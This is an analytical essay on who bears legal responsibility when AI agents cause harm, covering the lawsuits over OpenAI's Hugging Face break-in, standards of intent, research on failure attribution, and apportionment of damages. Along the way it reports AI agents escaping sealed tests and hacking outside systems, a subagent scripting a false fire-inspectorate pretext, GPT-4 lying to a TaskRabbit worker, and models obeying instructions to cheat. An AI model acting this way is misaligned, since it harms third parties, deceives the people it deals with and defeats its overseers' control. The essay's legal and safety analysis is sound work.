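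The FBI's director, Kash Patel, was more cautious still, telling Congress that the bureau should pursue people who create models "with the intention to commit a criminal act". Todd Blanche, the attorney general, has no plans to regulate AI but has promised to investigate anyone in the industry who breaks criminal law. Patel's approach would leave out some people whom existing law can reach. A developer might build a model for lawful research, discover that it is breaking into a rival's computers, and keep it running because the results are useful. By then the developer's intention would be criminal, whatever the model's original purpose.

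### The lawsuits since September

The legal actions that followed have been civil. On 29 September a nonprofit law group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), sued OpenAI in San Francisco. LASST accuses OpenAI's employees or officers of causing the break-in "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness", according to *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026). OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

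LASST relies on California's hacking law, which covers anyone who "knowingly" and without permission accesses a computer or causes someone or something else to access it. This law suits an AI agent better than the federal offence does, because it does not require the defendant to have done the accessing, and knowledge is easier to prove than intention. But a court would still have to decide what OpenAI needed to know. Knowing that the agents were breaking into outside systems may be enough, or LASST may have to show that someone knew Hugging Face was a target.

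The court may never reach that question. LASST was not the victim of the attack, so it must show an injury of its own, and it cites the dozens of hours its staff spent briefing people about the incident. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), but LASST will have to persuade the court that it was responding to a threat to its mission rather than preparing to sue. Its complaint also cites AB 316, which bars defendants in California from blaming an AI system's autonomy, but that law cannot prove what anyone at OpenAI knew.

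California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November after an investigation that began in September. He alleges that OpenAI created a public nuisance and engaged in unfair competition, partly by misleading people about its testing. According to Xinhua, the complaint states that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 losses of control but had publicly disclosed only 27. Bonta wants court orders, the company's profits from the alleged violations, and a $2,500 penalty for each.

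Bonta accuses OpenAI of having "knowingly tested a dangerous product" and blames its internal culture, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026). But he does not need to prove that anyone at the company wanted a break-in. He could win by showing that OpenAI misled the public, which would leave the question of intention unanswered.

OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). That would help Bonta show that the attack was foreseeable if the labs had identified the problem before July, but it helps OpenAI if they did so mainly because of the attack.

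### From an AI agent's act to a human state of mind

Criminal law distinguishes several states of mind, and a prosecutor who cannot prove intention may be able to prove another. The definitions of these states vary somewhat between countries. The examples concern a manager at the company whose subagent wrote the warehouse script.

| State of mind | Usual meaning | What the manager might have done |
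|---|---|---|
| Intention | Acting in order to bring something about | Told the subagent to pose as the fire inspectorate |
| Knowledge | Being aware of a fact, or practically certain of a result | Read the false script and let the call go ahead |
| Wilful blindness | Believing that a fact is very likely and deliberately avoiding proof | Suspected that the scripts were false and had them deleted unread |
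| Recklessness | Consciously taking a serious and unjustified risk | Knew the subagent had lied on earlier jobs and left it unsupervised |
| Negligence | Failing to notice a risk that a reasonable person would have noticed | Never considered that it might lie |

Recklessness seems the most natural charge against a company that keeps running a system after several warnings. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI "missed and failed to act on" such warnings. Someone who misses a warning may be negligent, but someone who understands it and does nothing may be reckless. OpenAI could argue that the risk was justified because developers need to know what a model can do before they release it. That argument is much weaker for the tests that resumed on 7 July, unless the staff had good reason to think they had fixed the problem.

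The knowledge may also be scattered among employees. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a bank had failed to report large cash withdrawals by a customer who used several cheques at once. An appeals court allowed the jury to treat the combined knowledge of the bank's employees as the bank's own. Prosecutors could use the same reasoning if one engineer knew that models had left the test environment and another knew that the tests were about to resume. They could not use it to combine several innocent purposes into a criminal one.

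Wilful blindness is harder to prove than recklessness. The US Supreme Court set out a two-part test for it in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011). Pentalpha, a Hong Kong company, bought a deep fryer made by the French company SEB and copied it. It then hired a lawyer to check for patents without telling him about the copying, and he found none. SEB sued Pentalpha for encouraging others to infringe its patent. That claim requires the defendant to have known of the infringement.

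The court held that a defendant is wilfully blind if it believes there is a high probability that a fact exists and takes deliberate steps to avoid learning of it. Pentalpha met both conditions. The judges rejected a lower court's looser test, under which "deliberate indifference to a known risk" was enough. This was a patent case, but the judges took the idea from criminal law, and federal courts have since used the test in criminal trials.

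That makes LASST's allegation of wilful blindness difficult to prove, at least if California's courts follow a similar test. Letting an evaluation run after a warning looks like indifference to a known risk rather than an attempt to avoid learning about it. Switching off safeguards that block dangerous behaviour is also different from avoiding knowledge of that behaviour. LASST would have a stronger case if it found that someone had cancelled a review of the logs because they feared what it would show.

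The Australian approach that Krook favours depends less on what any individual was thinking. *Productivity Partners v ACCC* (2024) concerned a private college that paid recruiters to sign up students, who took on government loans to cover the fees. The college knew some recruiters might mislead people or enrol them in unsuitable courses. To guard against this, it phoned new students to check that they wanted to enrol, and withdrew those who never took part. In 2015 it dropped both safeguards, and enrolments and revenue rose. Australia's High Court held unanimously that the college's conduct was unconscionable.

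Nobody had to order the recruiters to mislead anyone. Justice Edelman drew on the legal scholar Elise Bant's theory of "systems intentionality", which holds that a company reveals its intentions through the systems it sets up and keeps running. Under a related rule in Australia's Criminal Code, a court can find that a company authorised a crime if its corporate culture encouraged or tolerated the offence.

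This would let courts judge a company by its pattern of conduct. One escape from a sealed test suggests that the company intended to contain its models and failed. If models escape dozens of times and the company keeps testing in the same way, it is reasonable to say that it accepts escapes as part of its method. The more than 80 incidents could therefore matter, but some may have been trivial, and OpenAI may have changed its system in response to others. In the warehouse case, a single false script would show little about the other company's intentions. But if that company's subagents had posed as officials on 300 jobs and it had kept selling the service unchanged, a court could find that deception was part of the service.

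### What people do when they can leave the method open

Legal rules about intention assume that people who want a dishonest result will leave some evidence of wanting it. Experiments suggest that people who delegate can get that result while leaving much less evidence.

*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) reports 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants in total. In the basic task, people saw a die roll and earned more for reporting a higher number, so they could cheat by reporting a six after rolling a two. In one of the main experiments, with about 600 people, some reported the rolls themselves and others instructed a machine to do it.

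About 95% of the people who reported for themselves were honest, compared with around 75% of those who had to give the machine explicit rules, such as what to report when the die showed a two. About half were honest when they chose examples for the machine to learn from. Between 12% and 16% were honest when they only set a goal, by turning a dial between maximum accuracy and maximum profit. A similar pattern appeared when people could choose whether to delegate.

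The researchers also had people write instructions in ordinary language for either a human or an AI model to carry out. Human agents followed instructions to cheat fully in roughly 25 to 40% of cases, compared with 58 to 98% for AI, depending on the model. Warnings against dishonesty reduced the models' cheating but usually did not stop it. The most effective warning was a specific prohibition in the user's own instructions. These models date from 2023 and 2024, so the exact rates may not apply to current models.

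The results for the dial are striking, but they do not show what participants were thinking. Some who chose profit must have wanted false reports, and others may have avoided thinking about what the machine would do. A court would need to distinguish the two. The only obvious loss in the task was to the researchers' budget, and more people might be honest if they knew that a rival could lose $90,000.

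People can also get others to act selfishly for them without giving any instructions. In *Self-Interest through Delegation* (2010), Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber had participants either decide for themselves how much money to share with a stranger or hire someone to decide for them from among people competing for the work. The strangers received significantly less when someone else made the decision, and in many cases almost nothing. Participants didn't have to ask for this, because they could hire whoever kept the most money for them. A firm could do the same with AI agents by staying with whichever service gets answers and never asking how it gets them.

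Delegation also shifts blame. In *Shifting the Blame*, Bartling and Fischbacher (2012) gave one person a choice between dividing money equally among four people and a division that favoured that person and a second person at the expense of the other two. The first person could choose or let the second person choose. One of the other two could then pay to reduce the first two people's earnings. Punishment for the unfair division fell mainly on whoever chose it, even when the first person had delegated the choice. People delegated much more often when punishment was possible.

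Blame can even shift to someone who had no fair option. In *Shifting the blame to a powerless intermediary*, Oexl and Grossman (2013) let the intermediary choose only between two unfair divisions. The person who delegated still received less punishment than someone who chose an unfair division directly, and the intermediary received more than if they had not been involved. Blame did not shift in this way when the intermediary merely started a random selection. Jurors might therefore be too lenient towards a manager who delegated a doubtful job and too harsh towards the tasker. This is still a guess, because neither of these experiments on blame used an AI system as the intermediary, and the sums were small.

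### Deliberately vague instructions

A vague instruction should not count as proof of a guilty mind, because most instructions to AI agents don't specify a method. Suppose 1,000 managers ask their AI agents whether a rival's warehouse has opened, and 50 of them secretly hope the agent will use trickery. Treating vagueness as proof would convict 950 innocent people.

What a manager knew and did would be better evidence. A manager who had seen the agent lie on an earlier job and gave it the same kind of instruction again took a known risk. One who wrote "get the answer, and don't tell me how" took a deliberate step to avoid learning how the agent got it. That step would meet one of the two requirements of the *Global-Tech* test, but a prosecutor would still have to prove that the manager thought a lie was very likely.

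Deployers could also make it harder for managers to stay vague by requiring AI agents to ask before they lie. If an agent had to ask "May I say that we are calling on behalf of the fire inspectorate?", the manager would have to agree to the lie or refuse it. The *Nature* experiments suggest that more people would refuse if they had to state the lie explicitly. The exchange would also leave clear evidence of what the manager intended.

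### What could settle the question

The LASST case comes closest to a direct test, but only if the court finds that LASST can sue. A claim from Hugging Face itself would avoid that problem. The most useful ruling would concern a company whose staff knew that its AI agents were breaking into outside systems and could have stopped them, but did not. The court would have to decide whether the company "knowingly" caused the next break-in.

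Congress could settle the question for hacking by making it a crime to recklessly cause unauthorised access through an AI agent. OpenAI's weeks of warnings would then be central evidence. Anthropic's misunderstanding with its testing partner would probably be negligence at most, and so would not be a crime.

However, any rule based on what a company knows can make it risky for the company to look for problems. Anthropic found its three incidents by searching old records, and the first two organisations it reached had not noticed anything. Under a recklessness offence, a company that found such incidents would have to fix the problem or risk prosecution for the next one, while a company that never searched could say it did not know. Legislators could address this by requiring developers to review their tests and by limiting the use of promptly reported incidents as evidence against them.

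A new hacking offence would not cover the warehouse call, because nobody broke into a computer. The useful precedent would come from the civil law of deceit, which in England has covered indifference to the truth since *Derry v Peek* (1889). No manager at the other company made the statement or knew about it, so the rival would need a court to hold that a company is indifferent to the truth if it knows its AI agents regularly invent pretexts and lets them keep phoning people.

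## Whether responsibility can be traced and divided along the chain

If the rival persuades a court that someone in the chain acted wrongly, the court must still find the step where things went wrong, decide how large a part each party played, and divide the damages. These tasks need different evidence. A log might be enough to prove that the subagent wrote the false script, but not to establish which company was at fault. A company that was badly at fault may also no longer exist by the time the rival sues.

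### Finding the step that went wrong

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an AI model could find the faulty step by reading the log. Its dataset, Who&When, contains 184 logs from 127 systems in which teams of AI agents failed to answer a question. Three experts labelled the agent responsible and the "decisive error" in each log. An error is decisive if the team would have succeeded had it been corrected and the later steps allowed to adjust. If a log contained several, the experts chose the earliest. The labelling took them about 84 hours, and each was unsure of 15 to 30% of their own labels.

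The researchers tested three ways of using GPT-4o to find the mistake in a log. It read the whole log at once, read one step at a time and stopped at the first mistake, or repeatedly chose which half of the remaining log contained the mistake. Reading the whole log at once worked best for identifying the agent at fault, with an average accuracy of 53.5%. Reading step by step worked best for finding the exact step, but was right only 14.2% of the time. All three methods almost never found the exact step in the longest logs, which had 93 to 130 steps. They were better at showing which agent failed most often across many logs. That helps a company decide what to repair, but it would not settle a lawsuit about one phone call.

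Results have improved a lot since then. The best on the full dataset appear to be those in *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026). Its system maps which steps used information from earlier ones, flags suspicious steps and follows their effects. It then tries to determine which correction would have rescued the task. In one log, a web-browsing agent found a table of films, a second agent overlooked one of them when comparing two rankings, and the team answered five instead of six. The system correctly picked the comparison as the decisive error. With the same AI model, the new system found the exact step in 52.7% of logs, compared with 31.5% for the best of the three 2025 methods, so better models do not explain all of the improvement.

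*CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) came close to these results with a cheaper method, but did much worse on another dataset, LongRCA, whose logs average 156 steps. *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest score, from a system trained on part of a newer dataset, Who&When Pro, and tested on the rest.

| Study | Logs | Right agent | Exact step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Who&When | 53.5% | 14.2% |
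| Luo and colleagues | Who&When | 69.6% | 46.2% |
| Deng and colleagues | Who&When | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| Deng and colleagues | Part of Who&When Pro | 85.4% | 80.3% |
| Jin and colleagues | Part of Who&When Pro | Not reported | 91.4% |
| Luo and colleagues | LongRCA | 52.3% | 23.6% |

The scores for Who&When Pro are a poor guide to real disputes because its creators inserted the errors deliberately. On the two halves of the original Who&When, Jin and colleagues' system found the exact step in only 45.4% and 33.3% of logs. An investigator of the warehouse call would face an error nobody had planted, in two systems that had perhaps never worked together before.

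Even the accuracy figures for naming the right agent overstate how well these methods trace failures. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that a method can choose the wrong step and still get credit if the same agent performed both steps. A court would be unlikely to accept such a result, because it blames the right agent for the wrong action.

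There may also be no single right answer about which step caused a failure. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Kim and colleagues, 2026), three experts independently examined 289 logs and disagreed about the step in up to about 60% of cases. In one example, one analyst thinks the agents should have searched the web first, while another thinks it was fine to start by writing code. The paper argues that AI models score badly at identifying the step partly because the tests mark reasonable answers as wrong.

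The answer also depends on which rule researchers choose. Suppose one AI agent invents a fact and a second, assigned to check facts, misses it. Under Zhang and colleagues' rule, the fault lies with the invention, because it came first. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, would blame the checker, because the team could still have recovered until the check failed. In the warehouse case, the fault might lie with the orchestrator under the first rule, if ruling out deception in its request would have prevented the lie. Under the second, it might lie with whoever at the other company was supposed to review scripts. Both rules are sensible for deciding what to repair, but they weren't meant for deciding who should pay.

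A more basic problem is that these tools look for the cause of a failed task. The subagent did return an answer about the warehouse. If that answer was correct, a tool that started from the final result would find no failure to explain, and an investigator would have to specify the false call as the failure.

### Measuring each party's part

Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, offer a way to measure how much an act contributed to an outcome:

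degree of responsibility = 1 / (k + 1)

An act's degree of responsibility for an outcome is 1/(k+1), where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the act became decisive. An act that did not cause the outcome scores 0. If a candidate wins an election 11–0, five other voters would have to switch sides before any one vote decided the result, so each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. If the candidate wins 6–5, every winning vote is already decisive and scores 1.

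The warehouse tasker's call was decisive, because the warehouse would have stayed open without it. Nothing else has to change to make the call decisive, so k is 0 and the degree of responsibility is 1. Suppose instead that the subagent hired two taskers who phoned different people at the warehouse at the same moment, and either call would have been enough to close it. Neither call is decisive, because the warehouse would have closed without it. Removing one call makes the other decisive, so k is 1 and each tasker's degree is 1/2.

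Small changes in the facts can change the scores. If the first call had already closed the warehouse when the second came in, the second tasker would score 0, and the first tasker's score would depend on how the events are modelled. In an example Chockler and Halpern discuss, a girl's rock breaks a bottle just before her friend's rock would have. She scores 1 if the model allows the friend's perfectly accurate throw to miss for no reason, and 1/2 if it excludes that possibility as unrealistic.

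A tasker might say that the subagent would have hired someone else. In the basic version of the measure, that tasker still scores 1, because the calculation can hold fixed the fact that the replacement never called. Thompson rejected the same excuse on moral grounds.

The degrees are not shares of a whole, however, so they cannot be used to divide the $90,000 in the original case. The firm's question, the orchestrator's request, the subagent's script and the tasker's call each score 1, because the closure depended on all four. The warehouse manager's decision to close also scores 1, although the manager was the person deceived.

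Blame is a separate calculation, which takes account of what a party believed before acting. Chockler and Halpern define it as the degree of responsibility the party should have expected, averaged over the situations it thought possible:

blame = sum of (probability of each situation × degree of responsibility in that situation)

Suppose each of the two taskers knows about the other's call and thinks it 2% likely that the client is not really the fire inspectorate. Suppose also that a false call would certainly close the warehouse for no good reason, and a genuine one never would. Each tasker's blame for a needless closure is then:

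(0.98 × 0) + (0.02 × 1/2) = 0.01

So a tasker can have half of the responsibility, in this technical sense, and almost none of the blame. Someone can also have more blame than responsibility. In one example, a firing squad of ten marksmen shoots a prisoner, who dies. Only one marksman has live bullets, and none of them knows which one. That marksman has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the other nine have 0, but if each thought that all ten were equally likely to have the live bullets, each has a degree of blame of 1/10. Psychologists also distinguish responsibility from blame. According to *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026), which draws on several psychological models of blame, mitigating facts can reduce someone's blame without changing their responsibility.

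The hard part is choosing the probability, which the formula requires but does not determine. Chockler and Halpern describe a doctor who gives a patient a drug without knowing that it is dangerous for people with high blood pressure. The doctor's blame for the patient's death is 0 if judged by the doctor's actual beliefs, but high if judged by the beliefs the doctor would have had after reading the literature and checking the patient's blood pressure. They leave lawyers to argue about which beliefs should count. If a court decided that the two taskers should have put the risk at 40%, their blame would rise from 0.01 to 0.2.

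Some evidence suggests that the measure matches ordinary judgement. The survey *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) reports an experiment by Gerstenberg and Lagnado in which people judged the members of a group that had played a triangle-counting game. Chockler and Halpern's measure predicted those judgements better than asking whether the result would have been different without a given player, and better than scoring players by how far their counts were from the true number. A counting game is much simpler than a delegation chain, and nobody in it wanted to deceive anyone. Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave intentions out, so a manager who hoped for the lie and one who regretted it would get the same score if both were certain it would happen.

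### What an AI agent's design says about people

Mukherjee and Chang want courts to consider intention as well. Their Operational Agency Graph is a diagram with a point for each person, company and AI agent, and an arrow wherever one influenced another. The court labels each arrow light, moderate or heavy according to how much it matters for liability. Because an AI agent cannot be liable, the court examines three of its features as evidence about people. It treats the agent's goal as a proxy for intention, its ability to predict results as a proxy for foresight, and its safeguards as a proxy for reasonable care.

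Mukherjee and Chang's worked example is CreatorBot, the AI agent that launches subagents to copy protected material for a report on market trends. They suppose that the rightsholders' lawyers obtain its developer's files, which show that the developer rewarded CreatorBot mainly for gathering data quickly and gave legal checks a lower priority. CreatorBot's logs record a high probability of copyright infringement just before it goes ahead. Its only safeguard is a list of known pirate sites, which is easy to get around. They label the arrow from the developer to CreatorBot "heavy".

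The user's responsibility depends on the instruction. A user who innocently asks for a report bears little, especially if the software never reveals that it is launching subagents, while one who tells CreatorBot to get past the access restrictions on a competitor's research site bears much more. CreatorBot's delegation to its subagents adds no further blame, because it carries forward choices the developer and the user had already made.

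This example is persuasive mainly because so much of its evidence is about what people did. Engineers decided what to reward and which safeguard to install, and a court can ask them why. The AI agent's behaviour alone would show much less about what they intended. GPT-4 lied to a TaskRabbit worker although nobody had told it to, so the lie is not good evidence that the evaluators wanted one. Training can produce behaviour that its designers neither chose nor expected, and a bad result can come from malice, an honest mistake or anything in between.

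The logged warning, like the written reasoning of OpenAI's agents, does not show that anyone read it. Mukherjee and Chang would use it to establish what the developer should have foreseen, much as a drug company cannot call a side effect unforeseeable when its own trials predicted it. That is reasonable, but it makes the warning evidence of carelessness rather than intention. They go too far in suggesting that courts could also count knowledge contained in the training data, with limits still to be worked out. A model trained on much of the internet has processed descriptions of almost every crime and accident, so a developer could hardly call anything unforeseeable.

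In the warehouse case, the arrows from the firm and the tasker would probably be light. The arrow from the other company to its subagent could be light or heavy, depending on what the company had told the subagent to do when a business refused to answer, and on whether anyone had complained before. Mukherjee and Chang accept that judges or juries must choose the weights. They suggest that one internal email about a risk might justify a moderate weight, while a series of warnings that managers ignored for commercial reasons would justify a heavy one. The graph is therefore useful for identifying what evidence to look for, but it does not convert a heavy weight into a percentage of the $90,000.

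### Dividing the $90,000

Courts that divide liability usually have to estimate the percentages. Suppose a court finds the other company 60% at fault for the closure, the subagent's developer 30%, the firm 10% and the tasker not at all. The other company then turns out to be a false name and an abandoned account.

Under joint and several liability, the rival could collect the full $90,000 from the developer, which could then claim a contribution from the firm. If the two split the missing company's share three to one, in proportion to their own fault, the developer would end up paying $67,500 and the firm $22,500. Under proportionate liability, each party owes only its own share, so the rival bears the missing company's 60%.

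| Rule | Developer pays | Firm pays | Rival bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint and several, both can pay | $67,500 | $22,500 | $0 |
| Joint and several, the firm has no money | $90,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Proportionate, both can pay | $27,000 | $9,000 | $54,000 |

The result would depend on where the rival sued. English law generally makes each wrongdoer liable for the whole of a loss they caused together. California does the same for economic losses, but not for harms such as pain and suffering. Australian states mostly make each wrongdoer liable only for its own share when carelessness causes a purely financial loss. Under Pennsylvania's 60% threshold, only the company nobody can find would owe the full amount, so the rival would get $36,000.

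Neither rule makes a blameless party pay. If the court found that the firm had only asked a lawful question and the developer had taken reasonable care, the rival would recover nothing from either of them.

Joint and several liability can be harsh, since the firm could owe $90,000 for 10% of the fault if the developer also went bankrupt. But under proportionate liability, the rival would bear the missing share, even though it did nothing wrong and had no chance to check who was in the chain. Proportionate liability would also reward businesses for letting their AI agents pass risky work to companies that might vanish. The firm may be the best party to cover the missing share, despite its smaller fault, because its orchestrator chose the missing company, while the developer may have had no say in who used its software.

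A court may also be able to identify everyone involved but not which of them caused the harm. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired in the same direction and a shotgun pellet hit their companion in the eye. California's Supreme Court held both liable unless one could prove that the pellet was not his. The rival might rely on this case if the orchestrator had sent the same question to two companies, both had supervised their subagents carelessly, and no record showed whose subagent had arranged the call. The case would not help the rival if only one company had been careless.

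In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the same court went further. Judith Sindell blamed her tumours on a drug her mother took during pregnancy but could not identify which manufacturer had made the pills. The court allowed her to claim from the main manufacturers according to their shares of the market. Courts might adapt that approach if a few interchangeable AI services had made thousands of false calls, but it would be a strange way to handle a single call to one warehouse.

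### The records that would help

Chen and colleagues measured how much a fuller record helps in finding the faulty step. When their system could see only what each AI agent had written, it found the exact step in 17% of logs and the right agent in 54%. When it could also see the information each agent had received and how the developers had set up the team, the figures rose to 30% and 66%. When it could also rerun the work from a suspicious step, with changes, it found the exact step in 33%. They also judged that at least 21% of the failures in Who&When could not be traced reliably from the agents' output alone.

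Complete records help a good deal, but an automated investigator in these tests still chose the wrong step about two times in three, so a court would also need people to read the records.

For the warehouse call, the most important record would be the subagent's full input when it wrote the script, including the orchestrator's exact request and the other company's standing instructions. If the request mentioned the fire inspectorate, suspicion would shift towards the firm. If the standing instructions recommended posing as an official, it would shift towards the other company. If neither contained anything like this, investigators could run the same version of the subagent on the same input 100 times. If 40 runs produced a false identity, ordinary testing should have revealed the problem. If only one did, the other company would have a better case that it had taken reasonable care.

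Finding out what people knew requires a different record, one that shows who opened the logs or earlier complaints and when. The platform's bookings and call times would show whether a second tasker had phoned, which could reduce the first tasker's degree of responsibility from 1 to 1/2.

None of this would get the rival paid unless someone had also checked the legal identity behind each account. A platform's labels are not enough, since RentAHuman marked listings as human even when they came through its programming interface. Proof of insurance would be just as valuable, in case the company had no money.

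The other company would hold most of these records and might have good reason not to keep them. Courts can sometimes assume that evidence a party deliberately destroyed would have harmed its case. This assumption would help the rival if the company had deleted its logs after receiving a complaint, but probably not if it routinely deleted them every 30 days and the rival took two months to find out who had called.

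## What a hired person should have known

The other company may have deleted its logs, but the warehouse's phone records probably still show the tasker's number. So the first person the police or the rival can find may be the one who knew least. The innocent-agent doctrine protects a tasker who honestly believed the script. It is less clear how much a tasker can suspect before losing that protection, or what anyone owes a tasker who was deceived.

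### What a helper must know

In English law, the main test for people who help with a crime comes from *Johnson v Youden* (1950), which Krook quotes. A helper must know "the essential matters" that make up the offence, but need not know that they amount to a crime. In that case, a builder sold a house for £250 more than the legal maximum, and prosecutors charged three partners in the law firm that handled the sale with aiding him. The court held that two of them were not guilty because they knew nothing about the extra payment. The third knew about it but had wrongly concluded that it was legal, and the court told the magistrates to convict him.

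A helper can be guilty without knowing every detail of the crime. In *DPP for Northern Ireland v Maxwell* (1978), a man guided a car to a country pub, knowing that the people in it planned a terrorist attack but not whether they would use guns or a bomb. They used a bomb, and the House of Lords upheld his conviction. Timing can matter too. In *Rosemond v. United States* (2014), the US Supreme Court held that someone who helps with an armed drug deal is liable for the gun offence only if they learned about the gun early enough to have a realistic chance to walk away. A tasker who discovers the truth only after finishing a job has not knowingly helped with it.

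The warehouse tasker made the call personally, so the tasker's guilt depends on whether they had the mental state required for the offence itself. If the offence requires an intention to deceive, a tasker who believed the script is not guilty, even if believing it was gullible. Ordinary suspicion would not usually change this, although wilful blindness might.

### Carrying money for strangers

A person can be guilty of some crimes without knowing the facts that make the act criminal. Fraudsters often recruit people, known as money mules, who receive stolen money in their own bank accounts and send it on. The recruiter may call this a job in payment processing and let the mule keep a small commission. Many mules do not know the money is stolen.

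US federal law generally requires prosecutors to prove that a money launderer knew the money came from some kind of crime. In England, suspicion is enough. The Court of Appeal explained in *R v Da Silva* (2006) that a person must think there is a real possibility of crime, and that a vague feeling of unease does not count. German law goes further and allows up to two years in prison for people who were grossly careless in failing to realise where the money came from.

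Even an innocent tasker can lose money. If a tasker deposits a forged cheque for $5,000, keeps $250 and forwards the rest, the bank will normally take back the full $5,000 when it discovers the forgery, and the tasker loses $4,750.

A lower threshold is easier to justify for moving money than for making phone calls. There are few good reasons to pay a stranger to pass money through a personal account, and banks and police regularly warn against it. English law also gives people a defence if they report their suspicions and get consent before moving the money. A tasker with doubts about a phone script has no comparable procedure.

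### The killing of Kim Jong-nam

On 13 February 2017, two women smeared the nerve agent VX on the face of Kim Jong-nam, the half-brother of North Korea's leader, at an airport in Kuala Lumpur. He died soon afterwards. Siti Aisyah, from Indonesia, and Doan Thi Huong, from Vietnam, said North Korean agents had tricked them into thinking they were filming a television prank. Malaysian prosecutors charged both with murder, which carried a mandatory death sentence. Four North Korean suspects had already fled the country, according to DW's *Kim Jong Nam murder trial* (2019).

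The women's lawyers said that both had performed similar pranks before, Aisyah at least ten times. But in August 2018 the trial judge said he was not persuaded, and that the evidence so far pointed to a "well-planned conspiracy" with the four men, Euronews' *Trial to proceed for women accused of assassinating Kim Jong Un's brother* (2018) reports. According to The Independent, he took the women's hurrying to the toilets afterwards as an attempt to wash off poison, and said it was for them to explain their conduct. Huong's lawyers pointed out that she had touched her hair before washing her hands, which someone who knew about the poison would be unlikely to do. The judge ruled that the women had a case to answer, which was not a verdict.

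No court ever reached a verdict on whether they knew. In March 2019, prosecutors dropped the charge against Aisyah without giving a reason, which was not an acquittal, according to DW's *Indonesian freed in Kim Jong Nam murder trial* (2019). Indonesia's government had asked Malaysia to release her. Prosecutors refused to drop Huong's charge, a decision her lawyer called "perverse", according to the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank. Vietnam's government then put pressure on Malaysia too.

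UPI (2019) reports that on 1 April Huong pleaded guilty to a lesser charge of "voluntarily causing hurt by dangerous weapons or means", which had a maximum sentence of ten years. The court sentenced her to three years and four months, counted from her arrest, and she left prison in May.

The two women gave much the same account, but their cases ended differently, and diplomacy may have mattered as much as what either of them knew. The case also shows that the innocent-agent doctrine does little to help someone before trial. Aisyah spent two years in custody facing a possible death sentence, and no court ever cleared her.

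If the women were telling the truth, the earlier pranks made the last one easier to believe. Similarly, a tasker who has made 50 genuine calls about opening hours has less reason to doubt the next one. Records of those earlier jobs could be the tasker's best evidence of good faith.

### Should taskers have to check?

Krook suggests that courts may in time develop a duty for taskers to take reasonable care when dealing with AI agents. Taskers would have to consider whether an agent was making a mistake or giving an illegal order. In Krook's example, an AI agent asks a tasker to accept a huge transfer of money, and a tasker who agreed without checking would be negligent. The duty could become stricter as the public learned more about what AI agents do.

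Such a duty makes sense when the warning sign is in the task itself, but it would achieve little when the AI agent has divided a harmful plan into harmless pieces. In JURIST's surveillance example, a tasker who notes which car is parked outside a house could check the address and the client's name without discovering that other taskers are following the same person. The platform would be more likely to detect the plan because it can compare all the errands posted from one account.

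Checking also takes time. Suppose one phone job in 1,000 is part of a fraud and a check takes ten minutes. Taskers would spend about 167 hours to uncover each fraud, even if every check worked. If half of all jobs forwarding money were part of a fraud, they would uncover one for every 20 minutes of checking. It would therefore be reasonable to require checks for a short list of risky tasks, such as moving money, using someone else's identity or claiming to represent a public body.

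The penalty for carelessness also matters, because taskers who fear prosecution may delete their messages instead of giving them to the police. Police who cannot find the user may turn to the tasker, and Krook points out that the tasker's messages may contain the only surviving evidence of what the user wanted and what the AI agent decided for itself. For a careless tasker, losing the fee or access to the platform would be more proportionate than a conviction or a $90,000 debt.

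### Blaming the nearest person

Elish (2019) coined the term "moral crumple zone" in *Moral Crumple Zones*, and Tomašev and colleagues use it in their warning about human approval. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Operators shut off backup pumps because they thought there was too much water in the system, when there was too little. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, and the indirect indicator they relied on was misleading. Managers had also left a recurring blockage in the pipes unrepaired for weeks. Newspapers nevertheless reported that the main cause was human error. Elish accepts that the operators made mistakes, but other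 people had made those mistakes much more likely.

*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) applies the idea to a nurse who has to check a medical chatbot's advice and gets blamed for missing a dangerous recommendation. Nobody hired the tasker to supervise the AI agent, so blaming the tasker for the agent's mistakes is even harder to justify, unless the tasker noticed something wrong.

Several recent studies test parts of Elish's idea. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with about 1,800 people in total. Participants read about a two-member team at a bank that had made a harmful mistake, such as discriminating against loan applicants, without being told which member was at fault. They rated a human 7 to 14 points more responsible, on a 100-point scale, when the other member was an AI system than when it was another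 person. This happened even when participants imagined themselves as that human. They seemed to think the AI had less freedom to act differently.

Jurors might therefore blame a tasker more because the other party was an AI agent. But the experiments described teammates, whereas a tasker takes instructions. Nyilasy and colleagues note that people get less blame when they follow narrow orders, so the effect may be weaker for someone reading a fixed script.

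People who have no real choice also feel less responsible. In the experiment in *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 people supervised a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. Software offered them six, four, two or only one action. The last emergency always ended in a crash, and those offered only one action felt less responsible for it than the others did. Having two options instead of six made no clear difference. All participants could also refuse to act, but they did so in fewer than 2% of decisions.

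A tasker given a script is in much the same position as the people with one option, and may not think of refusing. The result is good evidence about how such people feel, but does not show that they deserve less blame. It also suggests a practical problem, since people who do not feel responsible for a script have less reason to question it.

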